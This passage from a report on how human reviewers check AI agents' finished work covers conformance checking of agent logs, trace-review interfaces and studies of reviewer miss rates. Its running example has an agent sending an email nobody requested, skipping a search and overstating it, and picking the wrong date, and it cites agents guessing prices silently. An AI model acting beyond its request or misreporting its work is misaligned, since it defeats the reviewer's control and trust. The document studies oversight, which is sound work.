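This only works if the log is complete. Kim and colleagues warn that the hooks that capture Codex's actions as they happen may miss some of them, so LEDGER also keeps the full transcript and records which parts of it the program did not recognise. A list of things an agent didn't do also needs a standard for which omissions matter, because the list could be endless. For example, it matters that the limitation agent never checked whether the contract was a deed, but not that it never read the client's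 annual report.

### Comparing the log with an expected procedure

Conformance checking, a branch of process mining, uses a written procedure as the standard for judging a log. It compares a record of events with a model of how the process should run. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main families of methods. One checks the record against separate rules, such as "every payment follows an approval". Another replays the record through a diagram of the process and counts the places where the two don't match. The third, which the paper calls the state of the art, lines up the record with the closest sequence of steps the model allows.

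For the limitation run, the translator first groups the log into tasks. If it counts only completed steps, the alignment looks like this:

| Expected step | Completed step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the contract | Read the contract | Match |
| Fix the date | Fix the date | Match |
| Search database A | Search database A | Match |
| Search database B | – | Missing step |
| Draft the note | Draft the note | Match |
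| Save the note | Save the note | Match |
| – | Email the note | Added step |

The technical name for a missing step is a model move, because only the model contains it, and an added step is a log move. Each normally adds to the cost of the alignment. The fitness score compares that cost with the worst case, in which nothing matches and every step on both sides counts as a mismatch:

fitness = 1 − cost of the best alignment ÷ cost of the worst case

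If each mismatch counts as 1, the best alignment has 2 mismatches and the worst has 6 + 6 = 12, so fitness is 1 − 2/12, or 0.83.

The comparison reveals the missing search and the email, an improvement on the self-report. It doesn't reveal the wrong date, because the agent did set a date at the right point in the sequence. The score would still be 0.83 if the agent had correctly counted from delivery, and it would be a perfect 1 if the agent had wrongly counted from the invoice but searched both databases and sent no email.

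The partner would do better to read the two mismatches than the score, because the score also depends on decisions she never sees. If the translator counts the timed-out search as a search, the log has seven steps and only one mismatch, so fitness rises to 1 − 1/(6 + 7), or 0.92, and the missing search is no longer reported. If the firm raises the penalty for an unrequested email from 1 to 5, fitness falls to 1 − 6/16, or 0.63.

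Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that conformance checking has concentrated on the order of steps, although researchers have extended it to data and to who does the work. They add that the technique is still not widely used, partly because it depends on process models that organisations may not have. A small firm, for example, may well have no written procedure for a limitation query.

### Conformance checking on AI agents

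Researchers have started applying process mining to agents. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) treats agents' runs as event logs to help developers separate variation intended in the agent's instructions from variation caused by the model's unpredictability.

*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the software company SAP, goes further in making logs usable by business users. The team built four agents to run an imaginary coffee shop and collected 371 runs, some with deliberately induced failures. Checking the runs against the set procedure, known as conformance checking, showed that the ordering agent left out the calculation of a total, and that the barista agent skipped its estimate of preparation time and then remade an item when the procedure didn't call for it. Comparing runs with similar orders also showed that the barista made the estimate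 in 13 cases and skipped it in 4. A firm could find similar inconsistencies by comparing how its agent handled many limitation queries, but not by reading one file.

Eighteen practitioners, mostly consultants, enterprise architects and process managers, then explored the results on dashboards. Of these, 83% reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency and 72% found the insights helpful or very helpful. Vu and colleagues collected these opinions but did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. One enterprise architect wanted a generated paragraph explaining the reasons for the result, so even people used to process diagrams may want prose.

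To catch the wrong date, a procedure has to cover the values in each step. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, adapt conformance checking in this way. Their rules can refer to the order of tool calls, the details the agent supplied and the results that came back. The score is:

compliance = 1 − weight of broken rules ÷ weight of all rules

Suppose the firm gives equal weight to four rules: read the contract before fixing the date, get results from both databases before drafting, send nothing without a request, and start the six years from the date on the delivery note. The limitation agent breaks the last three, so its compliance is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. The same run scored 0.83 for fitness. The difference comes from the rules, especially the fourth, which someone who understood limitation had to write. Elkoussy and Perez accept that experts in each field would have to write such rules,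 but did not study how well they would do it.

In a test of seven models on artificial arithmetic tasks with fixed procedures, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right but scored 0.74 for compliance. Qwen3-Next-80B scored higher for compliance, at 0.87, but got 43% of the answers right.

Software can also apply some of these rules before a tool call runs, in time to stop the email. Blocking a call with a warning, but letting the agent proceed if it insisted, improved compliance for five of the seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations led to the worst compliance for four of them, because the agents had no chance to recover.

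One of their rules, which needs no expert, requires every name, file path and number in an answer to appear somewhere in the tools' results. This would catch a date the agent invented, but 20 April 2026 passes because the calculator returned it. A refusal to answer also passes, since it contains nothing to check. In a test on questions about computer code, 20.9% of answers passed the rule, but a language model that judged whether the log supported every claim accepted only 6.4%.

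### What each operation would show the partner

| Operation | Wrong date | Missing search | Unrequested email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop routine steps | No, the line looks normal | Only if the rule keeps errors | Only if the rule keeps outgoing messages |
| Group steps into tasks | No | Only if the group carries an error mark | Only if sending has its own group |
| Restate steps in the profession's terms | Yes, if the wording names the invoice | Only if the wording mentions the failure | Yes |
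| Link each claim to its evidence | Yes, if she opens the page | In part, since "checked the case law" leads to one database | No |
| List requirements and assumptions | Yes, if the list includes the choice of date | Only if the firm requires both searches | Only if the firm restricts sending |
| Show what the agent did not find or do | In part, as an unverified result | Yes | No |
| Compare the order of steps with a procedure | No | Yes | Yes |

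Links from claims and a comparison with a procedure work well together, because the links expose the date defect and the comparison exposes the other two. A list of requirements and assumptions could on its own expose all three, but only if someone had foreseen each problem or noticed the agent's choice. The table shows what a careful reader could find in each form, so a hurried reader may find less.

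### Tools for developers

Many existing tools for reading agents' logs are meant to help a developer find out how to change the agent, whereas a partner reads a log to decide whether to accept the work. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool built at Microsoft that shows the messages a team of agents send each other. The developer can return to an earlier message, edit it and run the task again from there. An overview chart shows where each new attempt branched off.

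In the first part of the study, six people with computer science backgrounds looked for errors in two failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a version that lacked the resets and the chart. They described the errors equally well with both versions. They spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit, although the logs were only about 6,400 and 7,200 words long. In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors and tried to steer the agents to the right answer. They rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, but only two succeeded within 30 minutes.

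Technical knowledge made steering the agents easier. Some participants reasonably told the web-browsing agent to visit three sites before replying, but it could handle only one task per instruction. Nobody changed the agents' settings, apparently for fear of breaking something. The participants had experience with language models, so a partner would probably find steering them even harder.

The basic idea could still help her. If she could replace the invoice date with the delivery date and rerun the work from line 04, she would get a corrected note and see what else the mistake had affected. But Epperson and colleagues point out that a reset can't undo actions like sending an email.

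### When the translation is wrong

Language models perform or assist with most of these operations, and they make mistakes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) measured errors inside three systems that search for documents and write research reports. Components that condensed one document at a time had error rates from 0.9% to 14.9%, depending largely on the model. A component of one system that summarised all the documents from a search together had an error rate of 62.0%. Turning a long log into a short account is arguably closer to the second task, because it also combines many records. The 62% comes from a single system, so it is weak evidence of how often a log translator would go wrong, but it is a reason not to assume that the rate is negligible.

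An agent's summary of its work can be wrong and still match its final answer. Agents on long tasks often run out of room for their history, so they write a summary and continue from that. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 44 failed runs of such an agent. In one, the summary listed $531.00 beside a person's name, which didn't match the transactions in the log, and the agent used that figure in its final sum. An accountant who checked the sum only against the summary would miss the error.

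Summaries can also misstate what an agent may do. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found restrictions that the record did not support in 1.2–2.4% of agents' summaries, and unsupported permissions in 0.1–1.3%. Two AI readers confirmed these cases, but they read only the summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. False permissions were rarer, but they would matter more to the partner. If a translation of the limitation run wrongly stated that she had approved sending the note, she might never question the email.

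A second model could check the translation, but this calls for caution because the AI judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study was lenient. Kim and colleagues warn that LEDGER's graph may be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they keep the original records visible beside it, along with a record of how the software built the graph. A reviewer can then tell whether an error came from the agent or from the tracing. Yu and colleagues also recommend keeping the full tool history, because people may trust links too readily when the checks behind them are imperfect.

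A route back to the log lets the partner open the entries and pages behind every statement in the translation. "Searched the case law" would open lines 06 to 08, with the timeout explained in plain words. She would need to understand only those three lines to see that the statement overstated the search.

A reviewer can't use this route to find something the translation leaves out, because there is no statement to open. An ordinary program could catch some of these omissions by listing the log entries that no statement refers to. On a long run the list would be enormous, so it would have to start with errors, deletions and anything that left the firm. If the translation had left out the email, line 12 would be near the top.

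## Experiments on checking an agent's finished work

A readable account of an agent's run is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. In 2026, two research groups tested whether redesigned traces do this. They showed people finished runs, half of which had wrong answers, and compared a redesigned trace with a more ordinary one. In both experiments, the redesign saved time and made people more confident. Neither experiment showed that people caught more errors, but both were too small to rule out a useful improvement.

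The first experiment was the third of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research. Each study had twelve participants, all technology employees, and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface that shows a computer-use agent's trace.

### What people missed in the standard trace

In the first study, participants worked with the agent as it ran and could edit its plan or take over the browser. Each participant gave it three tasks at once: put a particular pizza in a shopping cart, list a cooking site's tuna appetisers, and calculate how much a family of four visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save with annual passes. The researchers then checked what the person and the agent had achieved together. Of the completed attempts, one of nine was wrong for the pizza task, five of ten for the recipe task and ten of twelve for the aquarium task.

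The most common problem in the aquarium task was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price. This happened in six attempts, and each time the agent estimated a price and carried on. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer.

The agent also made choices that nobody had specified. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and the three participants who noticed this disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers accepted such default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so stricter marking would have found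 more errors.

The one failed pizza order shows a different weakness. The participant read in the trace that three items had gone into the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer seemed unlikely. This is a sensible way to save time, but it works badly when the agent has estimated a ticket price, because the total still looks ordinary. Similarly, the limitation agent's answer of "20 April 2026" doesn't look odd until someone asks when the six years started.

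### Flowchart, Citation and Specification

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter summaries of a run. In each, a click opens the relevant screenshots with the important parts highlighted. The right-hand column shows how each summary might present the limitation agent's work.

| Design | How it works | The limitation run in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | Boxes for the main actions, arrows for their order, a frame around repeated steps | Read the contract → find the dates → add six years → search case law → write the note |
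| Citation | A short paragraph that gives the answer, the justification and an outline of the process, with clickable phrases | "The claim is in time until 20 April 2026, six years after the *date of breach* in the *contract bundle*" |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements, then a list of assumptions | ☑ Count from the date of breach. Assumes that the breach happened on the invoice date |

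The researchers wrote these summaries by hand from the agent's own account of its work. If the trace recorded a requirement as met, they ticked the box, even when the record was false. The limitation agent had, by its own account, counted from the date of breach, so that box would be ticked, and only the assumption underneath would give the partner a reason to doubt it.

Participants imagined that they had given an agent a task and returned after it had finished. They saw the question, the answer and one of the summaries, with the full trace available beside it. They could judge the answer right or wrong, or say they had too little information. Each design came with two wrong answers and one right one.

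| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Average time to check | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Participants' average estimate for doing the task by hand | 7.5 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 7.1 minutes |

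Specification may have done best because its errors were easier to find, since each design was tested on different tasks. The gap of six answers out of 23 could also be due to chance. The researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct reply for both of Citation's wrong answers and for one of the two under each of the other designs, so some participants counted as successful may not have found the mistake.

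With Specification, participants took longer to check the work than they thought the whole task would take them. If a partner needs nine minutes to check a seven-minute job, delegating it saves no time. The comparison is rough, because participants were thinking aloud as they worked and the scale for their estimates stopped at "10+" minutes.

The participants' comments help explain the ranking. The Flowchart shows little except the agent's process, and people often accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One participant thought the Flowchart would reveal an error only if a whole step rested on a wrong assumption. Participants praised Specification for showing what the agent had failed to find, and one thought the other two designs couldn't show this at all.

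A drawback of Specification was that people lost track of what the agent had done. They went back to the full trace eight times when using Specification, compared with four times for Flowchart and twice for Citation. On average, participants liked Specification best and the full Magentic-UI trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which would best help them check an answer, the full trace came first.

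### The combined interface

The third study tested an interface that kept the full trace and put the Specification lists next to it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether the agent had, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the supporting passage and screenshot, and a separate link opened the live website. The researchers again prepared all of this by hand from the agent's account.

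Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with a copy of the standard one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. For example, the agent calculated the saving from a museum membership as $195 when it was $265, and named one member of Apple's board when three fitted the description. Participants could browse the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

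People judged 72.9% of the answers correctly with the standard interface (35 of 48) and 77.1% with the new one (37 of 48). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't publish how these totals divide between right and wrong answers, but the split can be worked out from their table of results. The table has no entry for right answers that people rejected with the new interface, so they must have accepted all 24 right answers and caught 37 − 24 = 13 wrong ones. For the standard interface, the confidence ratings for rejected right answers have a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits two ratings, a 1 and a 2. People therefore accepted the other 22 right answers and caught 35 − 22 = 13 wrong ones.

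| What happened | Standard: number | Standard: mean confidence (1–7) | New: number | New: mean confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, caught | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Right answer, accepted | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Right answer, rejected | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |

The published averages confirm the reconstruction. Weighting the confidence scores by these counts gives 4.17 for the standard interface and 4.61 for the new one, compared with 4.17 and 4.60 in the paper. The average times also match.

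People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, even though the new one had carefully hand-made links to the evidence. The whole difference in accuracy therefore comes from two false alarms.

They did catch them faster, in 230 seconds on average compared with 271. The estimated effect was 0.65 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval ranging from a much larger saving to a slight loss of time. Across all judgments, the saving was only 12 seconds.

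The confidence scores seem more worrying. With the standard interface, people who accepted an answer were much surer when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so a supervisor could have treated a hesitant approval as a reason to check again. With the new interface, people were about as sure of the wrong answers they accepted (4.82) as of the right ones (4.71). There were only 11 missed errors per interface, and the confidence interval for the rise from 3.64 to 4.82 reaches down to about zero, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

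The researchers suspect that the cause is the green ticks, which are highly visible and sometimes wrong. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. A partner who did this with the limitation note would confirm that six years from 20 April 2020 is 20 April 2026, but might miss an error in the rest of the note.

Incomplete searches were another difficulty and accounted for two of the four wrong answers. In one, the agent left out two board members. In the other, it reported that no film met a set of criteria when one did. One participant said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete. Links in the answer could not point to the missing board members because the answer did not mention them.

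The experiment may have hidden a real benefit of the interface, because many participants used the browser to do the task themselves. Someone who does this will reach much the same verdict whatever the interface looks like. Several participants said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life.

### Live pages instead of a log

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach with HANSEL. Instead of describing the agent's work, it reopens the web pages that the agent relied on. Software does this automatically, in four stages:

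1. A program converts the log into a uniform list of steps, each with what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the page address.
2. It groups consecutive steps on the same page.
3. A language model (GPT-5.4) reads the request, the answer and the grouped steps. It picks out the pages a person would need to trace the answer, and copies the exact search terms, filters or facts that matter on each.
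4. The program opens those pages in a live browser, repeats the agent's clicks and filters, and highlights the copied items in red.

In one run, the agent was looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, a different city. The rebuilt page shows the wrong location in the search box, next to the correct student filter and price order. The reviewer can type "Detroit" into the box and get the right answer without starting again.

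The researchers compared the model's choices with the pages they had labelled by hand in their analysis of 96 runs. Of the pages the model chose, 80.2% belonged (precision), and it found 86.3% of the needed pages (recall). The model chose 227 pages and they had labelled 211, so these figures imply 182 correct choices, 45 unnecessary pages and 29 missing ones. An unnecessary page wastes a little of the reviewer's time, but a missing page is worse because the reviewer has no sign that it existed.

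About one in six of the highlighted items was also invalid. Some weren't visible on the page because the model had mistaken reasoning for page content. A reviewer might notice that nothing on the page matched, but might also assume the page had changed.

Fourteen people from a large research university then tested HANSEL against an interface that showed the agent's answer with links to its sources. Both interfaces offered the full step-by-step trace. Each participant did four tasks with each interface, and the agent's answer was wrong in half of the eight tasks. Participants had five minutes per task to submit the right answer, so they had to correct the agent's mistakes as well as spot them.

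On the tasks that people got right, HANSEL cut the average time from 168 seconds to 130. Screen recordings show that people using source links spent time switching back and forth between the answer and an outside browser, and some repeated the agent's sorting and filtering one step at a time. With HANSEL, people finished 23 of 46 correct tasks without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 with source links. They also rated the work as less effort with HANSEL, at 2.9 out of 7 compared with 4.4.

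Accuracy was 75.0% with source links (42 of 56 tasks) and 82.1% with HANSEL (46 of 56), a difference that was not statistically significant. Two of HANSEL's four extra successes came from tasks in which the agent was already right. When the agent was wrong, 17 of 28 tasks ended in the right answer with source links and 19 of 28 with HANSEL.

Confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Zhang and colleagues report confidence only for all trials together, so it is unclear whether people also became surer of the answers they got wrong. They saw some participants accept the result after checking only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had taken them correctly.

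### How much the two experiments can show

| | Microsoft's combined interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 technology employees | 14 people from a university |
| Compared with | The standard Magentic-UI trace | Answer, source links and full trace |
| Who prepared the evidence | Researchers, by hand | Software |
| What participants had to do | Judge the answer right or wrong | Submit the right answer |
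| Trials per interface | 48 | 56 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% → 77.1% | 75.0% → 82.1% |
| Success when the agent was wrong | 13 of 24 → 13 of 24 | 17 of 28 → 19 of 28 |
| Time | 271 → 230 seconds for errors caught | 168 → 130 seconds for tasks answered correctly |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.17 → 4.60 | 4.82 → 6.05 |

The success rates in the two columns measure slightly different things. A participant who noticed that the agent had searched the wrong city but then ran out of time would count as a success in the Microsoft study and a failure in HANSEL's.

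A rise from 75% to 82% would be well worth having if it were real. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of trials that an experiment would need with each interface:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.75 and p₂ = 0.821, n is about 520. HANSEL's experiment had 56, which gave it an 80% chance of a significant result only if HANSEL raised accuracy from 75% to about 94%.

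At four tasks per person with each interface, 520 trials would take 130 participants. The formula also assumes that every trial is independent, but a careful person's results on four tasks tend to be similar, which raises the number of participants needed. Having each person use both interfaces, as these studies did, reduces that number somewhat.

For a law firm, the more important figure is how often people catch the agent's wrong answers. Detecting a rise in that figure from 61% to 68% would take about 700 trials with wrong answers per interface, plus as many with right answers if the experimenters kept the half-and-half mix. Nobody has run an experiment close to that size. The results so far are compatible with a good interface helping people catch noticeably more errors or no more at all.

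### Where a check breaks down

A larger study of programmers suggests why looking at more evidence may not help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 Python programmers a coding agent and six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the researchers had the agent produce code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only the basics. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

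In one accounting task, the agent had to calculate a member's running total from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond the required automatic check. But in only 40 did they test something the task made risky, in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 they recognised it. In five cases, then, people had the evidence on screen but didn't see what it meant. A partner could make the same mistake by confirming that page 22 of the bundle has the date 20 April 2020 on it without noticing that the page is an invoice.

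Confidence was again little help in telling whether people had missed a defect. Of the missed defects with a confidence rating, 79% had a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the others. This doesn't prove that slowing down helps, since finding a defect also creates work.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 defects before seeing their results halfway through, and 18 of 35 afterward. In the second half they chose better checks and interpreted the evidence better, though they didn't check more often. The improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice. If feedback did help, showing reviewers the errors they had missed might work better for a firm than telling them to be careful.

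### When errors are rare

In both interface experiments, half of the answers were wrong. A law firm would soon stop using an agent with that error rate, so a partner will usually be checking for much rarer errors. Research on other kinds of checking suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

The best-known evidence comes from medical screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the images radiologists saw showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 images in a single session, in which half showed cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

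The clinic and the laboratory session differed in the number of cancers, but the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. However, laboratory experiments that change only the frequency of targets also find that people miss more of them when they are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes one with simulated airport baggage, in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

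*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, because "nothing here" was nearly always the right answer. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless item didn't reliably change. According to a leading theory, people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices, so a partner's experience may not protect her.

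Reviewers of agents' work already tend to accept it. With the standard interface in the Microsoft experiment, people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers but rejected only 2 of 24 right ones. If only one in fifty answers had been wrong, they would probably have accepted a larger share of the wrong ones, and the 54% catch rate would then be too high an estimate for ordinary use. How much too high is hard to guess. The miss rate for cancers was two and a half times as high in the clinic, but that ratio can't apply to the Microsoft experiment, where people missed 46% of errors, because the result would exceed 100%.

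The effect may be smaller in an office. Most of this research had people search pictures, whereas checking a legal note takes reading and reasoning. Caruso and colleagues also found a much larger effect when the experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, and they cite experiments in which the effect disappeared without this feedback. A partner checking legal notes rarely gets such feedback, and she may not learn that a note was wrong until the other side raises a limitation defence. In the meta-analysis, smaller studies also reported larger effects, which is a sign of publication bias.

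A run of good work by the agent might still make her check less carefully. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some participants met a hidden defect straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, and they resolved the defect in 12 of 24 cases. Others had one correct task in between, and they resolved it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is only a hint, but if the effect is real, a single success was enough to cancel the warning that the visible failure had given.

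A second reviewer often helps. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgments generally reduced errors. In one condition where 10% of the items were targets, however, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and adding more judgments did not lower the miss rate. A majority vote will miss any error that most reviewers would miss, so a firm would do better to investigate whenever one reviewer objects.

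A firm could also measure its own miss rate by adding notes with planted errors to reviewers' normal work, as long as it made sure that none reached a client. Evans and colleagues suggest that inserting known cases in this way could become a routine audit. Unlike the interface experiments, this would measure the miss rate at a realistic error rate. It might also make reviewers more alert, but that is less certain. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such test cases was no better for sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

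### Who took part

None of these experiments had practising lawyers or accountants check professional work. The Microsoft participants knew about agents, but eight of HANSEL's fourteen had never used an agent mode. Half of the HANSEL group came from computing and engineering, three from business and economics, and two from law. The two from law checked things like museum prices and football standings, where legal training doesn't help, so we would learn little about legal review even from a larger group doing the same tasks.

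Knowledge of the subject may well matter more than knowledge of agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners in Python resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. This is encouraging for a partner who knows limitation law but has never seen a tool call. However, there were only seven advanced programmers, and they still left 43% of the defects unresolved in their own field.

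Motivation could shift the results either way. A researcher sat in on the HANSEL sessions and asked for correct answers, which probably made people more careful than they would be when busy and alone. But getting the price of an aquarium ticket wrong wouldn't have lost anyone a client, and one of the programmers said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

The tasks were also narrower than a partner's job. Each had one correct answer, usually on a public website, and participants succeeded if they reached the right verdict or answer. By that standard, someone in the limitation example who corrected the date but never noticed the email to a colleague would have succeeded.

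## Comparing the agent's work with what the reviewer would have done

When a partner checks a trainee's note, she can ask whether the trainee did what she would have done. She can ask the same about an agent without knowing what a tool call is, because she already knows which event starts the limitation period, which document proves it and which databases a careful lawyer would search.

The comparison also helps the reviewer find omissions and assumptions, which are hard to find in a log. An omission leaves no entry, but she can notice it by checking the log against a list of the steps she expected. She could never list every assumption an agent might make, but if she expected a delivery date and finds an invoice date, she has found the assumption that matters. She also doesn't need the written procedure that conformance checking relies on.

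Taking the same steps as the reviewer is weaker evidence of competence in an agent than in a trainee, though. A trainee who picks out the delivery note probably understands why delivery matters, because the trainee and the partner learned the law in much the same way. An agent may take every step a good lawyer would and still make a mistake in one of them that few lawyers would make.

### Where the comparison goes wrong

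A reviewer can miss a mistake in one step when the overall method is sensible. The partner would have taken the same main steps as the limitation agent, but she would have counted from 3 March 2020, and the agent counted from 20 April. To find the mistake, she has to compare the facts used in those steps. Participants in the Microsoft studies similarly accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

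A sound method can also differ from the reviewer's own. If the partner would have phoned the client and a more careful agent reads the delivery note, both get 3 March and the difference doesn't matter. Sometimes the agent's method is better. Suppose the seller had shipped the goods from abroad and "delivery" under the contract meant loading, as the High Court decided in the case about oil-well tubing. An agent that counted from loading would reach an earlier deadline than a partner who counted from arrival at the warehouse. If she judged the agent's answer against her own, she would reject the correct deadline.

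Finally, the partner may share the agent's mistake. If she mostly chases unpaid invoices, she might reach for the invoice date out of habit, and the agent's answer would then match hers exactly. How much reassurance she should take from a match depends on how far their mistakes overlap. Suppose that on some kind of question the partner and the agent are each wrong 10% of the time, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer:

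| | Their mistakes are unrelated | She would make half of the agent's mistakes too |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1% of questions | 5% of questions |
| Share of the agent's mistakes that the comparison exposes | 90% | 50% |
| Share of matching answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

Some overlap is hard to avoid, because the partner and the agent work from the same documents.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

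The overlap may grow if the partner reads the agent's note first. Once she has seen "20 April 2026", she may find it hard to say what date she would have reached alone. The obvious remedy is for her to commit to an answer before reading the note. Most experiments on this and related remedies used earlier kinds of AI system, which recommended a single choice or played a game, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that do office work.

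In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think when they make a decision. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified the ingredient to remove in a quarter of the questions. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online.

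In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the first of three forcing designs, people made their own choice and could revise it after seeing the suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The table gives the results for choosing the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

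| | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people who never saw a suggestion still did far better on questions where the AI was wrong. Forcing also didn't improve results across all the questions. People chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. Those averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. This is a rough calculation from adjusted figures, and Buçinca and colleagues don't test the difference, but it suggests that people may have lost most of what they gained from forcing by doubting correct suggestions.

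The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports making people think, but it doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but no more difficult, and on average they liked them about as much. Only people who enjoy effortful thinking liked them significantly less (3.44, compared with 3.75), although they gained at least as much from forcing as the others did. When the AI was wrong, people generally did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a firm that chose a review method by asking its lawyers which one they preferred could easily pick a worse one.

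### After-Action Review for AI

The US Army devised After-Action Review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training exercises. The soldiers discuss what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what to change. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method for one person judging an AI. The AI in the study had learned by trial and error to play a strategy game in which two sides buy troops over up to 40 rounds.

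The right-hand column of the table applies their seven steps to the limitation agent.

| Step | In the game | For the limitation run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | A researcher explains the game and the review | The partner decides to check the date, the searches and anything the agent sent |
| 2. Explain the objective | The AI is trying to destroy an enemy base | The agent has to find out whether the client can still sue |
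| 3. Say what should happen | The reviewer answers "What do you think should happen in the next round(s)?" | "Count six years from delivery and search both databases" |
| 4. Say what did happen | The reviewer watches the rounds and describes them | "It counted from 20 April, searched one database and sent an email" |
| 5. Say why | The reviewer suggests a reason, notes anything good, bad or interesting on a card, and then sees the AI's explanation | "Perhaps it mistook the invoice date for the date of breach." Then she opens the log entries |
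| 6. Draw a lesson from these decisions | The reviewer says whether they would let the AI make such decisions for them, and what they would change | "I wouldn't let it choose the date. It should count from delivery" |
| 7. Draw a lesson from the whole review | The reviewer completes a questionnaire | "It can run the searches, but I'll check the dates" |

Reviewers repeat steps 3 to 6 throughout the game. Each time, they commit to an expectation before they watch the AI act, and to a reason for what it did before they see its explanation.

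Dodge and colleagues tried the method in two small studies, with 11 and 22 students. In the first, many participants said the questions kept their thinking organised. Only one found the method unhelpful, believing that experience with such games was enough to understand the AI's behaviour. Others found the questions repetitive. Each loop could take five to seven minutes. At that rate, a partner who used the loop for all five tasks in the limitation run would spend about half an hour reviewing two and a half minutes of work.

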